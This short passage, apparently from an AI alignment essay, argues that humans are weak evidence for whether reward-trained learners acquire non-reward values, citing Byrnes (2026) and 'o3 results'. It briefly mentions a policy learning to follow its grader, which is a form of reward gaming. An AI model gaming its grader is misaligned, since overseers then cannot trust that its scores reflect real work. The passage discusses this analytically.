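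People remain a good proof that reward-driven learning can leave a capable mind with values other than reward, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it will do so in another kind of learner. Byrnes (2026) has a further reason for caution, holding in *My AGI safety research* that the human brain's main learning algorithm differs from that of language models and is more powerful. The o3 results carry over poorly to brains for a similar reason. A policy can learn to follow its grader without computing a TD error, so the experiment is not evidence for or against any claim about dopamine.
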